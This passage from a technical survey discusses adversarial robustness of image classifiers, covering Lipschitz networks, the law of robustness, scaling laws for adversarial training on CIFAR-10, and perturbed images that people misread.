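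With a well-chosen temperature or margin, a 1-Lipschitz network with only 0.4 million weights reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The large LipNeXt reached 85.0% when trained without generated images, though it was designed for high certified accuracy. Béthune and colleagues' plots show clean accuracy falling as they adjust the loss for more robustness. They also found that a higher temperature requires more training images to close the gap between training and test accuracy. In these networks, clean accuracy therefore falls because of training for wide margins rather than because of the Lipschitz limit itself.

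### How many weights a smooth fit needs

Fitting data smoothly may take many more weights than just fitting it. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n training points with d input values each and a model with p weights, where p no longer stands for a probability. The labels contain some randomness, so even the best predictor makes errors of a certain average size, the noise level. If the model's training error is below the noise level by a fixed amount, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

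√(nd/p).

A model with about n weights can fit the points, but its Lipschitz constant is then at least of order √d. To keep the constant near 1, the model needs about nd weights. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55 and nd is about 154 million. The theorem leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so these figures are only orders of magnitude.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. It means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant L is close to its average value for almost all inputs:

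probability that |f(x) − average| ≥ t is at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where c depends on the distribution. With d = 3,072 and L = c = 1, fewer than one input in two million gives a value more than 0.1 away from the average. The argument then goes as follows for random labels of 1 and −1:

1. A function that fits the labels must be far from its average on many of the n points. For any one function, the probability of this is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
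2. Among N functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most N exp(−nd/L²). A fit is therefore unlikely unless log N is at least about nd/L².
3. A model with p weights of limited size behaves roughly like a collection of functions with log N ≈ p. So p must be at least about nd/L², which makes L at least about √(nd/p).

The factor d comes from assuming isoperimetry. Without that assumption, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) obtains a lower bound of order √(n/p), which would reduce the number of weights needed for CIFAR-10 from 154 million to about 50,000. Natural images probably lie between these cases, because they vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count allows.

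Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing d with a smaller "effective dimension", but call the resulting estimates highly speculative. Their estimate for MNIST is 1 to 10 million weights. This is about the right size, since in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy rose sharply at about 200,000 weights and reached roughly 95% at 3 million.

For ImageNet, they estimate that a robust network needs 10 to 100 billion weights, compared with 100 million to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. That estimate assumes 14 million training images. Robust networks usually train on 1.2 million, which lowers the estimate to between 1 and 10 billion weights. The largest LipNeXt, with 2 billion, is already in that range. Another estimate they cite puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40, in which case about 50 million weights would be enough. Because these estimates differ so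 much, the law is a poor guide to how large a robust ImageNet classifier should be.

The law also applies only to models that fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping can avoid the need for a huge network, which agrees with the results of Rice and colleagues.

For classifiers, whose Lipschitz constant depends on the scale of the logits, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace that constant with class stability, the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the nearest point with a different label. They prove that if a classifier's training error is clearly below the lowest error achievable on new data, its stability is at most of order

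√(p/(nd)),

or a small term that shrinks as d grows, whichever is larger. With p ≈ n, this is about 1/√d, or 0.018 for CIFAR-10 if the inputs have a typical length of 1. Large stability again requires about nd weights. This version of the theorem assumes isoperimetry and a finite collection of classifiers, with p standing for the logarithm of their number. For networks with continuously varying weights, they prove a similar result for the average margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, the quantity that determines a certified radius.

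They tested the prediction on small networks trained to at least 99% accuracy on the training images of MNIST or CIFAR-10. Stability and test accuracy rose in the same way as the networks got wider. But the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks reached only about 50% test accuracy, and none of the networks were adversarially trained. Stability is an average distance, so it can rise without any change in robust accuracy at a particular budget. The experiments agree with the theory but don't show how much clean accuracy a larger robust network would regain.

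### Scaling up adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the effect of size directly. They trained CIFAR-10 networks of 6 to 316 million weights with TRADES on 5 to 100 million generated images, almost always using each image only once. Seven versions of the image generators produced images of different quality. They then fitted the formula

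loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of images and E the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. Here β is a fitted exponent, not the TRADES weight. B and E depend on the quality of the images.

The best way to use more compute also depends on image quality. With good images, ten times the compute is best used to train about 3.6 times as many weights on 2.7 times as many images. With the worst images, the factors are about 5.4 and 1.9, because extra poor images help little. Earlier record holders had used far more compute than they needed. By following the formula, Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous record with 20% less computation in training and 70% less in classification.

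Their best network was trained on 300 million generated images and reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 71% for the previous record. RobustBench lists the network's clean accuracy as 93.68%. A WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES, a 2019 method, has a clean accuracy of 84.92% and about 53% accuracy under AutoAttack. With ordinary training, the same architecture has a clean accuracy of 95.29%. More data, larger networks and better training methods have therefore raised clean accuracy by 8.8 points and robust accuracy by about 20 points since TRADES.

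Later robust networks are the best evidence that much of the loss in clean accuracy is avoidable. TRADES originally lost 10.4 points, and later networks recovered an amount equal to more than four fifths of that. But ordinary networks also benefit from size and data, and the best now reaches 99.5%. The remaining 5.8-point gap includes the effect of that ordinary network's own extra data, so it doesn't measure the unavoidable loss.

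Further scaling looks much less promising. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 processors. Their best network took just over 10²¹, so the prediction extrapolates to almost a billion times more computation. It also assumes that training methods and architectures stay the same. The exact figure is very uncertain, but it is a strong reason to look for better methods rather than simply make training runs larger.

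Other scaling studies add little evidence about image classifiers. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that attack success fell by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights. But that trend covers random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, and a network can withstand all of these and still be vulnerable to gradient-based attacks.

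*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) studied adversarial training of text classifiers, including spam filters, and measured the compute needed to reduce attack success to 10% while keeping accuracy on ordinary text within 2 points of its starting value. Larger models needed a smaller fraction of their original training compute to do this. No model reached the target when trained against a weaker attack. The result is encouraging for large models, but changing words in a text is a different problem from slightly changing pixel values.

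### Perturbed images that people misread

Part of the predicted limit on robust accuracy comes from the test, because some attacked images no longer fit their original labels. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had perturbed to fool their best network, and estimated that this was true of about 10% of attacked images. People disagreed with the label "horse" for one perturbed picture of a horse, for instance. If that estimate is right, human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images would also level off near 90%, about where the scaling formula predicts that networks will.

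This is compatible with the distances that Yang and colleagues measured, which are several times the budget, because they measured only between pictures in the datasets. An attacker can create a picture that people would assign to another class even though no real picture of that class is nearby. So a classifier that agreed with people on every possible picture could not be fully robust at 8/255, but one that is both robust and accurate on the CIFAR-10 test set may well exist.

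Such pictures may also reduce clean accuracy. Adversarial training uses images perturbed within the same budget but keeps their original labels, so the network may learn to classify an image as a horse when it looks like something else. A better architecture or a larger training set would not remove this conflict, though a smaller budget would reduce it. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend limiting attacks to images that still fit their original labels. That would make the test fairer, but someone would have to judge which images still fit, and defences would be harder to compare than under a simple limit on ε.
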